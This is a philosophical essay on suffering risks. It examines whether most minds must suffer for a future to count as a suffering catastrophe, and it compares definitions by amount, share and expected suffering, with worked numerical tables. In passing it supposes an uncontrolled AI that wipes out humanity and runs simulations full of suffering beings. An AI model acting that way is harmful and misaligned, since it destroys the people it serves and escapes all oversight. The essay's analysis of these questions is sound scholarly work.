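# Must most minds suffer for a future to be a suffering catastrophe?

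## What a suffering risk is, and how shares differ from amounts

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an event that brings about suffering on an astronomical scale. The term comes from a small literature on the long-term future that developed alongside better-known work on human extinction. The usual examples are a tyranny that never ends and huge numbers of artificial minds that suffer without anyone noticing. The definition concerns the amount of suffering, and a future can contain an enormous amount even if it goes very well for almost everyone. Suppose a civilisation fills many galaxies and holds 10³⁵ minds (a one followed by 35 zeros). If nearly all of them flourish but one in ten billion is in agony, then 10²⁵ minds are in agony.

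One in ten billion of the roughly eight billion people alive today would be less than one person, but the same share of the imagined civilisation is 10²⁵ minds, about 10¹⁵ times the number of humans now alive. The proportions come from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), which has "unhappy" beings where the case above has agony. Althaus and Gloor count an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones as an s-risk. On their usage, then, an s-risk doesn't require most minds to suffer, or even one in a million. It is harder to say whether this is a sensible way to use the term, and how much should follow from it.

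Aird (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, uses "suffering catastrophe" for what happens when an s-risk comes true. Aird defines an existential catastrophe differently, adopting the philosopher Toby Ord's phrase "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the obvious way to destroy that potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists others, such as a nuclear war that leaves the survivors at subsistence level for good, or a permanent totalitarian regime under which most future people fare very badly.

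Aird argues that existential catastrophes and suffering catastrophes overlap, but that neither category contains the other. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) gives an example of each combination. Uncontrolled AI could cause both. An empty universe is an existential catastrophe without suffering, and a utopia is neither kind of catastrophe. A civilisation might reach its full potential while running "suffering subroutines", parts of larger computations that themselves feel pain, which would be only a suffering catastrophe.

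Some writers instead introduce s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk by Max Daniel, does this, as does *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish. Daniel's text, as he updated it in June 2019, allows for an exception. Someone who believes that happiness outweighs suffering in a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness could regard humanity's potential as fulfilled there. For that person, this universe would be an s-risk but not an existential risk. Someone who takes "potential" to mean a future without severe suffering would count it as both. The two can agree about every mind in that universe and still disagree about what "potential" means, because they disagree about what makes a future worth having.

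### Where the idea came from

Brian Tomasik put a collection of essays on utilitarianism online in June 2006, according to *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, a page Issa Rice began on the Timelines wiki. His most relevant essay is *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011), which he revised heavily over the next two years. Althaus and Gloor say he "essentially coined the term" there.

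Tomasik asked whether there will be more suffering or less if humans or their successors settle space, and he put the probability of more at about 70%. Much of his reasoning is about energy. Life on a planet's surface captures a tiny fraction of what its star gives off, and a civilisation that harvested much more of it could run many orders of magnitude more intelligent computation. That civilisation might also rescue suffering animals on other worlds, if there are any, but Tomasik still expected total suffering to rise unless the "suffering density" of the new computation was exceedingly low. His estimate doesn't count happiness, which he says in a footnote would plausibly increase with colonisation as well.

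The Foundational Research Institute opened in July 2013, the same month Tomasik ran a Facebook poll to find a name for it. Althaus and Gloor's essay came out in September 2016. In June 2017 Daniel presented the idea in Boston at a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In March 2020 the institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk. It explained that the old name had come to seem "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group, and that it had kept "suffering" out of the new one because academics tend to associate the word with direct charity and activism (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) still gives reducing s-risks as its aim.

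This history probably explains why the definition is based on the amount of suffering. The people who shaped the concept wanted to know how much suffering the future would contain and how to reduce it. The number of happy minds elsewhere doesn't matter for that purpose.

### One small future and one large one

Comparing futures requires a scale of welfare, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Zero on this scale is the neutral level, where a life is neither good nor bad for that individual. The share of sufferers is the fraction of all minds whose lives fall below zero. Total welfare is the sum of the welfare of all minds. Greaves describes a "totalist" view on which this sum, taken over everyone who ever lives, gives the goodness of a state of affairs as far as welfare goes. Average welfare is the total divided by the number of minds. Median welfare is the welfare of the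 middle mind when all minds are ranked from worst off to best off.

In a hypothetical future with 1,000 minds, 990 live at +10 and the other 10 at −500. The happy minds contribute 9,900 units and the sufferers subtract 5,000, which leaves a total of +4,900 and an average of +4.9. The median is +10 because most of the minds are at that level. The share of sufferers is 1%.

Now multiply each group by 10¹⁵.

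| | Small future | Large future |
|---|---|---|
| Minds | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Minds below neutral | 10 | 10¹⁶ |
| Share of sufferers | 1% | 1% |
| Average welfare | +4.9 | +4.9 |
| Median welfare | +10 | +10 |
| Total welfare | +4,900 | +4.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Amount of suffering | 5,000 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

The share, the average and the median have not moved. The amount of suffering is 10¹⁵ times what it was. (So is the amount of happiness, which is why the total grows too.) A little algebra shows why. Write N for the number of minds, s for the share of sufferers, d for how far below zero the average sufferer lives, and h for how far above zero the average happy mind lives. Then

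amount of suffering = N × s × d

average welfare = (1 − s) × h − s × d

N appears in the first formula but cancels out of the second. With the numbers above, the first gives 1,000 × 0.01 × 500 = 5,000 and the second gives 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. The two futures have the same share, average and median, although one contains ten miserable minds and the other ten thousand trillion. Any test for suffering catastrophes that uses only those three figures must therefore classify both futures the same way.

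These numbers are stipulated. Nobody can measure a mind's welfare to the nearest unit, and Baumann notes that measuring happiness and suffering against each other at all raises fundamental questions. But the point about N holds on any scale where copying a population leaves each individual's welfare unchanged.

Shares can also mislead when the population does not grow evenly. If 9,000 more minds at +10 are added to the small future, the share of sufferers drops from 1% to 0.1% and the average rises to +9.49, but the same ten minds are still at −500. The share also ignores how much each mind suffers. In the original small future, ten minds at −1 would make up the same 1% as ten minds at −500, with one five-hundredth of the suffering.

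Baumann thinks it plausible that the ratio of happiness to suffering will improve in the future, but unclear whether the absolute amount of suffering will rise or fall, because the population may become vastly larger. In the running example, if the share of sufferers falls tenfold, to 0.1%, while the population grows 10¹⁵-fold and the depth of suffering stays the same, the proportion improves greatly but there is 10¹⁴ times as much suffering as before.

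History may hold a smaller example of this pattern. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that technology has enabled massive increases in suffering on Earth while plausibly raising the average quality of human life. Its main evidence is factory farming. Meat producers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 on, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. The example is a bit loose because the average covers humans, while the suffering is that of chickens and pigs. An average over all of them might have fallen. The number of animals killed is also only a rough measure of how much they suffered. Still, the example shows that the average quality of human life can rise during the same decades as a very large increase in suffering.

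The amount and the share can come apart in the opposite direction too. Rozas (2023), in a *Review of the book* *Avoiding the Worst*, which Baumann published in 2022, imagines an immense population spread through the universe. Every life in it is wonderful except for a few minutes of very mild discomfort. No life is anywhere near the neutral level, so the share of sufferers is zero, but the discomfort adds up across so many minds that the total is astronomical. Rozas finds it implausible to treat this as a serious s-risk and suggests looking at average well-being instead, or at the number of lives in which the bad outweighs the good. He admits that these measures have unpalatable implications of their own. (The table avoids his problem by fiat: it counts as suffering only the depth of lives below zero, and ignores bad moments inside good lives.)

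### Catastrophe, balance and priority

People who ask whether a mostly happy future could be a suffering catastrophe often have one of three questions in mind. They may be asking whether such a future counts as a suffering catastrophe, whether it is bad on balance (so that it would have been better if none of it had existed), or whether preventing it should come before other work. A person can answer yes to any one of these and no to the others.

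On the usual definitions, whether an outcome is a suffering catastrophe depends on how much suffering it contains, though the definitions differ over how much is enough. There is a strong case for calling the large future in the table a suffering catastrophe, and none for the small one. Whether an outcome is bad on balance also depends on how much good it contains and how many units of happiness make up for a unit of suffering. If one unit of happiness is enough, both futures in the table come out positive. Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) illustrates the difference between the two questions. Her city is a paradise that lasts only as long as one child suffers alone in a locked room. Many readers feel that such a city should not exist. But one child's suffering is not astronomical, and Tomasik, in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, considers Omelas much better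 than almost anything the real future is likely to hold.

Some people who work on s-risks define them partly by whether suffering outweighs the positive value in the future. In a forum exchange, *Question about terminology for lesser x-risks and s-risks*, someone who had done research on reducing s-risks reserved the term for astronomical suffering that is also "enough to make the value of the future negative". Alien factory farms would count if the aliens' suffering outweighed the positive value in everyone else's lives. For suffering below that threshold, the researcher suggested the term "catastrophic suffering risk".

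This usage matches the ordinary sense that a catastrophe is a bad outcome overall, and it gives a clear meaning to the claim that an s-risk is worse than extinction. But it has the awkward consequence that two people who agree on every fact about a future could disagree about whether it is a suffering catastrophe, because they weigh happiness differently. It is also awkward that a future could leave the category because enough happy minds were added in another galaxy, with no change for those who suffer. The researcher was not troubled by this, reasoning that nothing changes sharply at the boundary and that a risk just below it deserves the same treatment as one just above it. That seems right as practical advice, but it also means that the label by itself gives little support to an argument about what to do.

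Daniel makes this last point against his own side, by rejecting an argument for putting s-risks first: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. "Worst" here refers to scope (how many individuals an outcome affects) and severity (how badly it affects each of them). A risk can rank worst on both and still be a poor target if it has no chance of happening, if nobody can do anything about it, or if plenty of people are already working on it.

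The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide gives three premises for prioritizing s-risks: that people ought to focus on the long-term future and can predictably improve it, that reducing intense suffering in that future is among the most important things to do, and that the most effective way to reduce it is to focus on preventing the worst plausible outcomes. None requires most minds to suffer or the future to be bad overall, and the guide says that someone optimistic about the long-term future could still make s-risks a top priority. Someone else could accept that an outcome would be a suffering catastrophe but give preventing it a lower priority. Baumann expects this of classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. They have reason to prevent s-risks, but may think it more important that humanity survives to have a vast future.

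Deciding that an outcome would increase suffering doesn't settle what to do about it. Tomasik thinks space colonisation will probably multiply suffering, and he cares about that more than about the happiness it might bring, but he advises people who share his values not to fight it. He expects somebody to colonise space whatever they do, so he would rather they offered to accept colonisation if its supporters agreed to stronger safeguards against the suffering it could cause.

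## How much suffering the definitions require

Whether a minority of minds could suffer enough for a suffering catastrophe depends on what counts as "astronomical" suffering, which people who work on s-risks have defined in two ways. At first they compared the suffering an event would cause with all the suffering in Earth's past. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since switched to comparing it with the suffering people should expect in the future. Neither comparison involves the number of happy minds. Under the older test, though, the share of minds that would have to suffer depends on the size of the future. It ranges from almost zero to more than 100%, meaning that some futures would not qualify even if every mind in them suffered.

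### Compared with Earth's past

In 2017 Daniel defined an s-risk as the risk of an outcome in which severe suffering reaches cosmic proportions, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use nearly the same wording. This test is absolute because its threshold is an amount of suffering, which the past has already fixed. *Non-Negligible*, an undated essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, still uses a test of this kind, but sensibly counts only the past suffering "that we know of".

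Definitions differ on whether the suffering must be severe. Daniel's requires this, as does Sotala and Gloor's, but the absolute test in Baumann's FAQ requires only suffering on an astronomical scale. Rozas's immense population with its few minutes of mild discomfort is an enormous s-risk if severity isn't required, and not an s-risk at all if it is. One version of the wiki entry by ignoranceprior and colleagues says that a universe tiled with mildly unhappy experiences would likely be an s-risk but very likely not a fate worse than death. Another version replaces mild unhappiness with severe suffering and concludes that arguably every s-risk is also a "hyperexistential" risk, meaning a risk of fates worse than death on an astronomical scale.

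None of these writers quantifies "vastly". Rozas complains that it is hard to find exactly when a scenario becomes an s-risk. He counts suffering throughout the galaxy as one but not hurting his finger, and he is less sure about the rise of industrial animal farming. It wasn't an s-risk under the definition in Baumann's book, because the total suffering was not astronomical on an unprecedented scale. Rozas finds this definition too restrictive and would rather include any future scenario that may bring about "substantial amounts of suffering". That might include factory farming, but it would also include many ordinary disasters, and "substantial" is no easier to define than "vastly exceeding".

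Under the absolute test, the sufferers can be a minority because the future population could be so large. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. They argue that if even a small fraction of those lives were hellish, the suffering would vastly exceed that from all the atrocities, abuses and natural causes in Earth's history. The Center for Reducing Suffering likewise thinks that a disaster affecting only a "tiny fraction" of such a population could be astronomical. Neither source gives the fraction, but it is easy to calculate.

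### The smallest share that counts

As before, N is the number of minds in a future, s is the share of them who suffer, and d is how much the average sufferer suffers. Two more quantities are necessary. H is all the suffering on Earth so far, and k is how many times over an outcome must exceed it to exceed it "vastly". The amount of suffering in the future is N × s × d, so the absolute test is

N × s × d > k × H

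and dividing both sides by N × d gives the smallest share that qualifies:

s > k × H ÷ (N × d)

If the population doubles, half the share of minds needs to suffer to produce the same total suffering. If minds could suffer more intensely than any animal so far, the required share would be even smaller.

H is hard to estimate. One rough approach is to assume that each past sufferer suffered as much as each future one will. Then H is the number of past sufferers (P) times d, so d cancels and the condition becomes s > k × P ÷ N. Setting k to 1,000 is arbitrary but seems a fair reading of "vastly".

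Suppose first that only humans count. On common estimates, roughly 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Counting all of them as sufferers, which if anything makes the threshold too high, puts it at 10¹⁴ future sufferers, a thousand times as many. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy beings, where 10¹⁴ sufferers would be a share of one in 10²¹. The 10²⁵ unhappy beings in that future are about one in 10¹⁰ and exceed the threshold by a factor of a hundred billion.

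Counting insects changes the conclusion. *How many animals are there in the world*, a post on Simon Mustoe's blog, reports an estimate by Tomasik of about 2 × 10¹⁹ individual animals, nearly all of which must be invertebrates. The common ancestor of insects lived about 480 million years ago, according to Live Science's *How many species of insects are there on Earth?* If there had been as many animals as now for that whole time, and each had lived for a year, about 10²⁸ animals would have lived so far. This estimate is very crude, since early populations may have been much smaller and many insects live for only weeks. But with one-year lives, the total would still exceed 10²⁵ as long as the average population was more than a thousandth of Tomasik's figure.

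So if an insect's life counts for as much as that of one of Althaus and Gloor's unhappy beings, their event would add only about a thousandth of the suffering that has already occurred on Earth. To be an s-risk on the absolute test, it would need 10³¹ sufferers, which is one mind in ten thousand in a future of that size. The table gives the smallest share of minds that would have to suffer in three sizes of future, still with k at 1,000 and equal suffering per sufferer. The last row is for a future with ten million galaxies, 10¹¹ stars in each and 10²⁵ minds around each star.

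| Minds in the future | Smallest share if only humans count | Smallest share if every animal life counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (one star) | 1 in 10¹¹ | No share is enough |
| 10³⁵ (Althaus and Gloor's example) | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 10⁴ |
| 10⁴³ (ten million galaxies) | 1 in 10²⁹ | 1 in 10¹² |

The top right cell is unusual because a future around a single star would fall short of the absolute test even if every mind suffered as much as the average past animal. With between 10³¹ and 2 × 10³¹ minds, a future can meet the test only if more than half of them suffer. In larger futures a minority is enough, and it is usually a tiny minority for the populations that worry people in this field. Whether an insect's life should count for as much as a human's, or for anything, is a separate question.

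A count of lives also leaves out how long they last. If the 10²⁵ unhappy beings lived for a thousand years each, they would suffer for about as many years in total as all the animals in the rough estimate above. They would each have to live for about a million years to bring their total to a thousand times that of the animals.

In one scenario, the value of H doesn't matter. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide discusses a civilisation that spreads wildlife to other planets, either by making them habitable or by sending life there to evolve. If nobody protects the animals from predation, disease and other harms, each planet would on average produce as much suffering as Earth's evolutionary history. With more than k such planets, the total would exceed k × H. This holds however much an insect counts, as long as animals count for something and the same weights apply to Earth and the new planets.

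### Compared with what people expect

The center now defines s-risks as risks of events that would cause "cosmically significant" amounts of suffering, and it measures significance against expected future suffering. Expected suffering is the average across possible futures, weighted by their probability. In this average, the center includes only "action-relevant" suffering, which is suffering that Earth-originating intelligent life may have some control over.

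Gloor gave two reasons for the change in a comment under Aird's post. Under the old definition, a "galaxy-wide utopia where people still suffer headaches every now and then" could count as an s-risk, and readers took this to mean that the whole future ought to be prevented. He says nobody intended that, but he and his colleagues had received a lot of feedback over the years that it was off-putting. His other reason was that people who hear the term applied to things that even a strongly suffering-focused person would never prioritize may conclude that s-risks in general are unimportant. Gloor thinks s-risks under the new definition are unlikely to be a negligible concern for most people who care about the long-term future, except perhaps those who weigh utopia and dystopia equally. They could still turn out negligible in practice if very bad futures are improbable enough or nobody finds a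 good way to prevent them.

The headaches pass the old test, at least in the version without "severe". Suppose 10³⁵ people live in this utopia, and each one's headaches add up over a lifetime to a millionth of the suffering in an average human life so far. Together, the headaches amount to 10²⁹ average lives' worth of suffering, which is 10¹⁸ times the suffering of the 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived (leaving animals out). Now suppose there is a 1% chance of an equally large future in which everybody suffers as much as the average human has so far. That possibility alone adds 10³³ lives' worth to expected future suffering, ten thousand times as much as the headaches.

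So there is a fraction in the new definition, but it is a fraction of expected suffering. A toy forecast with three possible futures makes this clearer:

| Possible future | Probability | Units of suffering | Contribution to the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bad | 9% | 100 | 9 |
| Very bad | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |

The expected suffering is 109.9 units, but it is a bit unclear what to compare with it. Taken literally, the definition compares it with the amount of suffering in each future. The very bad future has about 91 times the expected suffering, the bad one has 91% of it, and the mostly good one has less than 1%. Someone might instead compare how much each future contributes to the expectation, which is about 91%, 8% and 1% respectively. On either reading the very bad future is significant and the mostly good one isn't, but the bad future looks much more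 important on the literal reading.

These definitions don't depend on how many minds are happy. The 10,000 units could belong to everyone or to one mind in a million, so a future can be an s-risk even if only a tiny share of its minds suffer. Most minds can also suffer without the suffering being significant, since a single poor settlement where most people live slightly below neutral might contain only one unit.

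The definition should also be clear about what it means for an event to "bring about" suffering. If everyone is practically certain that a terrible event will happen, expected suffering already includes it, and its occurrence barely raises the expectation. It would be strange if the event stopped being an s-risk for that reason. The obvious fix is to ask whether the difference in suffering between the world where the event happens and the world where it doesn't is large relative to expected suffering.

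The label can also change when nothing about the event does, and this problem is harder to fix. Suppose new evidence raises the probability of the very bad future in the table from 1% to 50%, while the probability of the bad one stays at 9%. Expected suffering rises to about 5,000 units. The bad future still contains 100 units of suffering, but that is now 2% of the expected amount instead of 91%, so it may no longer count as an s-risk. Measuring outcomes against expected suffering is a reasonable way to decide what to work on, but it's an awkward way to classify them, because two people with different forecasts will disagree about whether the same outcome counts.

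Headaches would again be an s-risk for someone who was certain that the future would be the galaxy-wide utopia, because headaches would be all the suffering that person expected. Gloor's practical reason still applies, since an optimist who mainly wanted to reduce future suffering would have nothing bigger to work on. But calling headaches an s-risk also brings back the off-putting connotation.

Althaus and Gloor's own example may not pass the new test, although it comes shortly after the new definition in their essay. They mention that some notable effective altruists expect the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering, which they consider far too optimistic. But if that figure is right, and a future with 10³⁵ happy beings has a 1% chance, then the expected number of happy beings is at least 10³³. If happiness and suffering are equally intense, the expected number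 of unhappy beings is then at least 10²⁷, and the extra 10²⁵ unhappy beings in the example are at most 1% of that. With a ratio of a thousand to one, they are at most 0.001%. Althaus and Gloor could make the example pass by giving such large futures a tiny probability, but it seems more likely that the example suits the old definition and nobody revisited it.

The restriction to action-relevant suffering exists because, as Althaus and Gloor point out, suffering beyond anyone's influence might dwarf the rest. If unreachable parts of the universe held a billion units in expectation, even the 10,000 units in the table would look insignificant. The restriction also excludes past insects, which nobody can help any more. Future insects still matter if people can affect them, both as possible victims of an event and as part of the expected suffering it has to stand out from.

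### When the sufferers must outnumber the happy

Sotala and Gloor compare the number of unhappy people with the number of happy people in their classification of outcomes, but not in their definition of s-risks. They begin with a simplified calculus in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, never existing as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. If unhappy people outnumber happy ones, the sum is negative, and under this calculus it would have been better if nobody had existed.

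In a net suffering outcome, the unhappy outnumber the happy at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they outnumber the happy among all the people who will ever live. An astronomical suffering outcome requires only a fraction of the population to be in hellish suffering at some point, as long as the total suffering far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. An outcome can belong to more than one of these types.

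Even the two net types don't strictly require most minds to suffer. If 40% of people are unhappy, 30% are happy and 30% are neutral, the unhappy outnumber the happy but aren't a majority, and the median person is neutral. Outnumbering the happy and being a majority are equivalent only when nobody is neutral.

"Net" can mislead here because it refers to numbers of lives, not total welfare. If 51 people have welfare of −1 and 49 have +100, Sotala and Gloor's definition makes this a net suffering outcome, although total welfare is +4,849. In the small future of the running example, 990 happy minds outnumber ten miserable ones, so it isn't a net suffering outcome. That would still be true if the ten were at −5,000 instead of −500, even though total welfare would then be far below zero.

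A net suffering outcome can be temporary. One century might have 6 billion unhappy people and 4 billion happy ones, and the next 1 billion unhappy and 99 billion happy. The first century is a net suffering outcome, but over both centuries the happy outnumber the unhappy by 103 billion to 7 billion. Sotala and Gloor think most value systems would want to avoid the first century, though some might accept it in exchange for many more happy lives later.

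A pan-generational outcome can occur even if the unhappy never outnumber the happy at any one time, provided the unhappy die younger. Suppose a world always contains 60 happy people who live for a hundred years and 40 unhappy people who live for one year, with a new person of the same kind replacing each one who dies. The happy outnumber the unhappy at every moment, but over a century there are 60 happy lives and 4,000 unhappy ones. For a future with many short-lived animals, or digital minds that run only briefly, it matters a good deal whether one counts the minds that exist at a time or the lives that ever exist.

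Sotala and Gloor use the types mainly to compare suffering with extinction. They expect that many value systems would want to prevent a merely astronomical suffering outcome, but would not consider it as bad as extinction. A classical utilitarian, for instance, might accept an astronomical or even a net suffering outcome if that was the unavoidable cost of creating a larger number of happy people. They say that the same utilitarian would avoid a pan-generational net suffering outcome under all circumstances. That follows if every life counts as +1 or −1, but a utilitarian who adds up welfare would welcome the 51 people at −1 and 49 at +100, even if they were all the people who would ever live. (Sotala and Gloor also discuss theories based on rights. If a person has a right not to suffer needlessly, an outcome that violates it is bad to that extent whether or not the victims are in the majority.)

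### Where existential catastrophe comes in

People may think a suffering catastrophe has to involve nearly everyone partly because of how some authors introduced the idea. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks as risks of outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He mapped risks by scope, from one person to all generations, and by severity, from bearable to terminal. Daniel puts s-risks at the far end of both scales. He describes them as threatening all sentient life in the universe and adding a lot that is positively bad, whereas extinction removes everything valuable for future generations. Sotala and Gloor's version of the map has a "global hellscape" in the corner, beyond extinction, and they describe the worst suffering risks as those that affect everyone.

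To argue that suffering can be worse than death, Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom considered incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed to be worse than dying. They concede that the patients were anticipating these conditions rather than reporting from experience, and add that some people in such conditions have chosen voluntary euthanasia where the law allows it. This is decent evidence that individual lives can fall below neutral in the person's own judgment. It doesn't show how many such lives make a catastrophe, but Sotala and Gloor also write that suffering risks needn't affect every member of humanity to be as bad as extinction.

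Whether a suffering catastrophe is also an existential one depends on what counts as humanity's potential. Baumann points out that if fulfilling that potential requires a future without severe suffering, every s-risk is an existential risk by definition, including the suffering subroutines he describes.

Althaus and Gloor hold that the event in their example isn't an existential risk, but they allow that it might be one in a weak sense, because the 10²⁵ unhappy beings could have been happy instead and so some positive value has been lost. If each happy life counts as +1 and each unhappy one as −1, the loss is 2 × 10²⁵ out of roughly 10³⁵, or about one part in five billion, which is hardly a drastic curtailment.

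Daniel's universe, one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what else could have happened as well as on how one weighs happiness against suffering. On the same scale, its value is 0.75 − 0.25, or half that of a completely happy universe. If a completely happy universe was possible, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering should still say that humanity fell far short of its potential, perhaps far enough for an existential catastrophe. If the suffering was an unavoidable side effect of creating the happiness, the same person can regard that potential as fulfilled.

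Aird, who had drawn diagrams of the overlaps, listed a decision to lock in vast nonhuman suffering as an existential catastrophe, and a reader asked why. He replied that destroying humanity's potential essentially means ruling out anything close to the best possible future, and that a future with astronomical suffering is quite likely not close to it. But he conceded that even the best possible future might conceivably contain vast suffering. He also notes elsewhere in the post that, on a sufficiently suffering-focused view, anything short of the near-complete eradication of suffering might be an existential catastrophe. Someone with that view could count the galaxy-wide utopia with headaches as one.

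Other cases, such as a permanent and brutal worldwide tyranny, are clearly both kinds of catastrophe. Aird also considers an AI that wipes out humanity and then causes suffering by running huge numbers of simulations containing sentient beings.

More speculatively, he suggests that human extinction could be a suffering catastrophe even if it causes no suffering on Earth. There may be vast numbers of suffering beings elsewhere in the universe whom humans could one day help, and who would go without help if humans died out.

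## Which minds are counted, and how

Suppose that the 10²⁵ unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example are all digital workers, and that there are no other digital workers. The share of sufferers in this same catastrophe is then 100% among the workers, but still about one in ten billion among all minds.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide describes a similar case in which those in power force astronomical numbers of digital beings to do the computing that an intergalactic civilisation needs. The guide compares this to slavery. Slaveholders generally didn't aim to cause suffering (corporal punishment aside), but they permitted it because they gave their victims no moral consideration. People who think that way about a class of beings will probably leave it out of their statistics too, and a census that covered only the civilisation's citizens would record no sufferers.

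A different weakness of using the share of affected minds is that anyone can make it 100% by counting only the victims. The share is informative only if people can define the group without knowing who suffers, as with all digital workers or all farmed chickens.

We also need to define "all minds". In *Towards Welfare Biology*, Ng (1995) proposed a science of how well animals' lives go, and pointed out that some creatures might perceive the world without ever feeling good or bad. They might see colours, for instance, but neither enjoy nor dislike them. Their welfare would always be zero. It seems better to leave such minds out of the count, because a civilisation that built a hundred of them for every other mind would cut its share of sufferers about a hundredfold without helping anybody.

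Including past minds can also distort the share. On the crude estimate above, about 10²⁸ animals have lived on Earth so far. If most of them had bad lives, most minds in history would still have suffered even if the future held 10²⁵ perfectly happy minds around one star. If the future held 10³⁵ happy minds, those animals would be at most one in ten million of all minds. To judge how good or bad a future is, it makes sense to count only the minds in it.

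Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, study what a large "background population", which nobody's choices affect, does to moral theories. One of these is average utilitarianism, on which a world is better the higher its average welfare. Suppose B background minds have average welfare b, and an event adds n minds with average welfare w. The overall average changes by

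n × (w − b) ÷ (B + n)

If B is far larger than n, this is almost exactly n × (w − b) ÷ B. B is the same for every option, so n × (w − b) determines their ranking, and the number of new minds matters again. Average utilitarianism then gives nearly the same rankings as a critical-level view, which adds up how far each life is above or below a fixed level. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice.

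The same formula works for shares, with the share of sufferers in place of average welfare. If the background population is large enough, an enormous catastrophe changes the overall share only slightly, but one with twice as many victims changes it about twice as much.

### Lives or moments

Ng defines an individual's welfare using a graph of how good or bad they feel over time. Welfare is the area above the neutral line minus the area below it. One can count the lives with negative welfare overall, or measure how much time individuals spend below the line.

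Suppose an animal lives for ten days, nine at a welfare level of +10 and one at −20. Its total is +70, so it isn't a sufferer if we count whole lives, but if we count days, one in ten is bad.

Counting whole lives assumes that pleasure at one time can make up for pain at another. Belshaw, in *What is the Point of Wild Animals?*, denies this for nearly all animals. People can accept pain for the sake of something better later, and can look back and judge whether it was worth it. Belshaw thinks animals can't do either. He thinks a fox that gnaws off its leg to escape a trap is driven by present pain and fear, not by a calculation about life after the trap. He argues that because the fox has no conception of its life as a whole, nobody else can assess that life as a whole either. More of its life may be good than bad, but in his view its pleasures can't make up for its pains.

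As Tomasik describes Belshaw's view, an animal suffering at one time is a different "organism-moment" from the same animal at another time, so the pleasure of one can't justify the suffering of the other. Tomasik disagrees with many of Belshaw's premises and calls his views about animals' mental abilities "at least not obviously correct". But he agrees that future pleasure can't justify inflicting pain, and he applies this to humans too. He says of a girl whose relatives buried her alive that the enjoyment of other "person-moments" doesn't compensate for what she went through.

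An animal may not have to understand a trade-off to benefit from it. A dog can't weigh the pain of an operation against ten more healthy years, but most owners would say that the dog benefited overall. Belshaw's argument is more convincing for the beings that McMahan (2021) calls "unconnected individuals", who feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires, intentions, hopes or fears. Nothing in such a being's mind links one moment to the next, so its whole life seems a poor unit to count.

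Counting time for every mind avoids having to decide how long a moment is. If people were counted by lives and unconnected animals by moments, the result would depend on that decision. With one-second moments, an animal that lives for ten days would contribute 864,000 units, while a person would contribute one.

### People and short-lived animals

The choice between counting lives and counting time matters most for animals that die young. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, note that many species produce thousands or tens of thousands of offspring at once, and that the vast majority starve or are killed by predators shortly after birth. Ng argued in 1995 that animals that die before they can mate probably have negative welfare. If he is right, most animals in these species are sufferers when each life counts once.

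Ng had also concluded that total suffering in nature exceeds total enjoyment, but he and Groff later found an error in that argument. In the model, n animals fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds. Success brings enjoyment and failure brings suffering, and both use up limited evolutionary resources. Natural selection favours the largest possible gap between how good success feels and how bad failure feels. Since failure is n times as common as success, suffering uses up resources n times as often. As n rises, more animals suffer, but selection therefore makes each of them suffer less relative to how much a successful animal enjoys its success.

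Which effect is larger depends on how efficiently resources turn into feeling. Groff and Ng give an example in which feeling grows with resources to the power of ¾. If there are n failures per success, each success then brings n³ times as much enjoyment as each failure brings suffering. With ten failures per success, ten out of eleven animals suffer, but total enjoyment is a hundred times total suffering. If the power is ¼ instead, the same proportion of animals suffer, but total suffering is more than four times total enjoyment.

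Groff and Ng found no direct evidence about which kind of function is realistic, and they conclude that evolutionary theory alone doesn't determine the balance of suffering and enjoyment. Their model is also very simple, because successful animals only enjoy themselves and unsuccessful ones only suffer. But it shows that this balance can vary widely even when 91% of animals suffer.

The problem is starker in a future that includes people. Suppose 10¹⁰ people each live 80 good years and 10¹³ small animals each live one bad week.

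| Method of counting | People | Animals | Share of sufferers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By head | 10¹⁰ lives | 10¹³ lives | 99.9% |
| By time lived | 8 × 10¹¹ years | 1.9 × 10¹¹ years | about 19% |
| By time, with an animal's time weighted at one hundredth | 8 × 10¹¹ years | 1.9 × 10⁹ weighted years | about 0.24% |

Every row covers the same people and animals. Almost all of them suffer when counted by head, but the sufferers are a minority when counted by time, and their share is close to zero when the weight is applied.

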